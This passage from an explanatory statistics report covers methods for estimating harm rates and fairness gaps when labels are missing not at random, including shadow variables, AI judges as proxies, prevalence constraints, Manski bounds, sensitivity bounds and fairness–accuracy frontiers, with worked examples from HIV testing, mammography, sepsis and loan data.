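| Selection model, both | 37% (33–41) | 21% (17–25) |

Every version suggests that women with HIV were more likely than other women to refuse the test. The gap between women and men is much less certain. It is 11 points with imputation, 16 with the interviewer as the instrument and 6 with the voucher. Neither instrument was truly random. Managers introduced the voucher because participation was low, although recipients looked similar to other people interviewed in the same month. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which applies selection models in seven African countries,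 recommends using the models as one source of evidence among several.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is nearly the reverse of an instrument. It is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, is unrelated to who gets a label. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) give an example in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers' reports were missing, possibly because of what the teachers thought of the child, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's view is related to the teacher's, but probably doesn't affect whether a teacher with a given view fills in the form. This assumption would fail if worried parents pressed teachers to reply.

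An AI judge's verdict can play the same role for a chatbot. In the follow-up example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 240 of the 1,000 conversations. The labelled ones include 24 flagged and 6 unflagged harmful conversations, and 24 flagged and 216 unflagged harmless ones. If labelling depends only on harm, each harmful label stands for some number of conversations, w₁, and each harmless label for another number, w₀. The labels must add up to the judge's totals:

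24w₁ + 24w₀ = 240

6w₁ + 216w₀ = 760

The solution is w₁ = 6.67 and w₀ = 3.33. The 30 harmful labels therefore represent 200 conversations, the correct number. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the same answer because it makes the same assumption. An auditor should solve the equations separately for each group, as with that correction.

The assumption fails if the judge's verdict affects labelling. Suppose the company makes the report button more prominent when the judge flags a conversation, and this doubles the chance of a label. The raw harm rate is then 17%, but solving the equations gives 8.2%. The solution implies that 66% of harmful conversations and 29% of harmless ones got a label, and both rates are possible, so nothing in it looks suspicious.

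The shadow variable also has to distinguish enough outcomes. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough for a yes-or-no outcome. Miao and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for a three-level outcome unless one makes further assumptions. Without those assumptions, an auditor who grades harm as none, moderate or severe would need a judge that gives at least three different scores.

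### Known rates and expert decisions

Sometimes an outside source gives the harm rate for the whole population. This helps correct the level of the groups' scores but doesn't determine the gap between them. In an earlier example, two groups had true harm rates of 20% and 30% and a response ratio of 3, so their observed rates were 43% and 56%. If the groups are the same size and the auditor knows the overall rate is 25%, the auditor can recover both true rates by assuming that the response ratios are equal. But a true rate of 25% in both groups, with response ratios of 2.25 and 3.86, would produce the same observed rates and the same overall rate.

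Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, combine a known disease rate with an assumption about doctors. Their model gives each patient a risk that depends on recorded features and one hidden factor, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of a test rises with this risk, but features such as race or age can also affect it directly. The two constraints are:

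- **Prevalence.** The average risk across tested and untested patients must match the known rate of the disease.
- **Expertise.** Some features affect testing only through risk. For example, a doctor might test taller patients more often for a cancer that is more common in tall people, but not because of their height as such.

A feature that meets the expertise constraint resembles a shadow variable, except that it must be unrelated to testing among patients with the same risk rather than the same outcome. Heckman's model is a special case of Balachandar and colleagues' model, for continuous outcomes. They prove that in this case fixing one of the model's parameters cannot, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In their 200 simulated data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

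Balachandar and colleagues then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large health study. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women had a breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics. The tested women account for about 1.5 points of this, so the constraint implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. If the true overall rate were 2.5%, the rate among untested women would be about 2%, so a small error in the outside figure could greatly change the estimate for this group. National statistics also miss undiagnosed cancers.

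Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimates of breast cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts other evidence. Britain offers routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are unusually likely to have cancer. With the constraint, the estimated risk rose with age. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is useful evidence that the predictions extend to untested women, though those who returned may not be typical.

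Balachandar and colleagues did not apply the expertise constraint to race, socioeconomic status, genetic risk or age, because each might affect testing directly. In a subgroup audit, assuming that race affects testing only through risk would rule out undertesting by race from the start. Their estimates suggest that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the sample included too few of them to rule out chance.

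### Estimating the outcomes of untested patients

Chang and Wiens developed their method for data in which researchers have counted untested patients as healthy. It uses expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to those estimates. The method first fits a model to the tested patients, then repeats two steps until the estimates settle. The first step keeps the tested patients' results and assigns each untested patient the model's current estimate of their risk. The second refits the model to these values, with a penalty if the predicted risk times the patient's chance of being tested doesn't fit the recorded label. For untested patients, the penalty lowers the predicted risk most where a test was likely.

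Although the method is grouped with remedies for MNAR, its assumptions are strong enough to make the test results MAR. Chang and Wiens assume that the recorded features contain everything relevant to both the disease and the decision to test, except the patient's group, which may affect testing but not the disease. A doctor's unrecorded impression would break this assumption. The method also can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test. Under the same assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would be right with enough data, so the method's advantage is in small or uneven samples.

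Chang and Wiens measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate. A gap of zero means the model works equally well for both groups at every threshold. In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested one group twice as often as the other, although that group had half the disease rate. Their method had a typical gap of 0.030 and an AUC of 0.787. Counting untested patients as healthy gave an AUC of 0.657. Using only tested patients ranked people slightly better, with an AUC of 0.815, but its worst gap across the simulated diseases was 0.083, compared with 0.060 for their method.

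They also simulated biased testing in 5,301 real hospital records used to predict sepsis. The method had an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the recorded outcomes before any were hidden. Its fairness gap was 0.105, smaller than that of five of the eight alternatives. One of the three with a smaller gap ranked patients worse than chance, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model is good.

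### Bounds without assumptions

Without any of these assumptions, an auditor can report the full range of harm rates that fit the labels, an approach that the economist Charles Manski set out in 1989. As shown earlier, with coverage c and an observed harm rate q, the true rate must lie between

c × q and c × q + (1 − c)

The lower limit is the harm rate if every unlabelled case was harmless, and the upper limit is the rate if every one was harmful. Suppose two groups each have an observed harm rate of 10%, but 90% of cases are labelled in the first group and 60% in the second. The first group's true rate lies between 9% and 19%, and the second's between 6% and 46%. The second group's rate could therefore be anywhere from 13 points lower than the first's to 37 points higher.

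The range for the gap is as wide as the two unlabelled shares combined, here 10% + 40% = 50 points, so only higher coverage would narrow it. Bounds can still show which group has the higher rate when coverage is high and the observed gap is large. If both groups had 90% coverage and observed rates of 10% and 30%, the true gap would be between 8 and 28 points.

Accuracy scores can have even wider bounds. In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical example of cancer screening, 25 patients with abnormal images and 360 with normal ones had no biopsy. The corrected sensitivity was 57%, but without assumptions it could be anywhere from 12% to 94%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 360 patients with normal images, because any of them might have a cancer that the imaging missed.

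### How much selection would explain a gap

An auditor can also ask how different the response ratios would have to be for an observed gap to disappear. Rearranging the odds formula gives

true odds ratio = observed odds ratio / (r₂/r₁)

The true odds ratio is 1, meaning no gap, when r₂/r₁ equals the observed odds ratio. Suppose the observed harm rates are 10% and 20%, which give odds of 0.111 and 0.25 and an odds ratio of 2.25. The gap would vanish if group 2's response ratio were 2.25 times group 1's. This would happen if harm had no effect on labelling in group 1, while in group 2 harmful cases had a 45% chance of being labelled and harmless cases had a 20% chance. Both groups would then have a true harm rate of 10%.

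Whether a factor of 2.25 is plausible depends on how people were selected for labelling. A factor that large would be surprising if reviewers chose cases in the same way for both groups. It is harder to dismiss for voluntary votes, because Morandi and Viswanathan consider a range of 1.5 to 6 typical across systems and measurements for different groups are lacking. The auditor should also allow for chance. If the 95% interval for the observed odds ratio starts at 1.3, a factor of 1.3 is enough to make the data compatible with no gap.

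### Bounds with limited selection

An auditor can assume a limit on how much labelled and unlabelled cases differ, which is weaker than assuming that labels are MAR but stronger than assuming nothing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets this limit separately for each combination of recorded facts. One version of the method assumes that the harm rate among unlabelled cases lies between two multiples of the rate among similar labelled cases. The example below applies this assumption to the two groups with 90% and 60% coverage, ignoring other recorded facts.

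| Assumption about unlabelled cases | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 minus group 1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm rate as labelled cases | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Between half and twice that rate | 9.5–11% | 8–14% | −3 to 4.5 |
| Any rate at all | 9–19% | 6–46% | −13 to 37 |

Rambachan and colleagues show that instruments and proxy outcomes can supply the limits. They assume that a proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often in labelled and unlabelled cases. Suppose an AI judge agrees with 95% of human labels in group 2 and flags 8% of the group's unlabelled conversations. Under that assumption, 5% of its verdicts on the unlabelled conversations are wrong, so the harm rate in those conversations is between 3% and 13%. The group's overall rate is then between 7.2% and 11.2%, a far narrower range than 6% to 46%.

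This assumption can fail even if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on labelled and unlabelled cases. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% would agree with the truth in 94% of cases if 10% were harmful, but in only 87% if 30% were. When harm makes a label less likely, harm is more common among unlabelled cases, so the judge may well agree with the truth less often on them.

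Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on 372,346 personal loan applications to an Australian bank. Only about a third of the applications led to a loan and so had a recorded outcome. Among those loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. The team then allowed applicants without a loan to be more likely to default than similar applicants with one, by up to a chosen factor. The bounds on the two income groups' errors did not overlap until that factor reached 1.69. The score could therefore be equally accurate for both groups only if the true factor is at least 1.69 for some applicants.

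The conclusion depends on the measure of accuracy. The score ranked applicants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.616 for people with lower incomes and 0.603 for those with higher incomes, and the bounds overlapped widely once the factor reached 1.25. However, its predicted risks were further from the outcomes for people with lower incomes.

### Comparing algorithms when outcomes are missing

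An auditor can sometimes tell that one algorithm is better than another without knowing how accurate either one is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study such comparisons for two groups in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. An algorithm is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no other algorithm does better on one of three measures (accuracy for each group, and fairness between them) without doing worse on another. In their main result for MNAR labels, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between the groups in the share of people who get a positive decision. The fairness measure doesn't require labels.

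The comparison is possible because missing labels matter only where two algorithms disagree. Suppose the current algorithm and a rival disagree on 100 people in each group, and 70 of them have labels. The rival is right for 55 of the 70 and the current algorithm for 15. Even if the current algorithm were right for all 30 people without labels, it would be right for 45 in total and the rival for 55. The rival therefore makes at least 10 fewer mistakes in each group, whatever the missing labels are. If it also doesn't widen the difference in positive decisions, it is better on all three counts.

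Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test over all possible algorithms. They fill in every missing label by assuming that the current algorithm's decision was right, which favours that algorithm the most. They prove that if another algorithm can still reduce both groups' errors without making the decisions less equal, then there is a single algorithm that does so under every possible set of missing labels. They also show how to construct the algorithm with the largest guaranteed improvement. The result requires some labels of both outcomes for every kind of case. If labels are MAR and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being labelled, the data determine the frontier itself, and the test also works with other measures of accuracy and fairness.

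This could matter in American employment law, which can forbid a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data. The test will also often be inconclusive when many labels are missing. If only 50 of the 100 disputed people had labels and the rival were right about 40 of them, the current algorithm could still be right about 60 of the 100, made up of the other 10 with labels and all 50 without.
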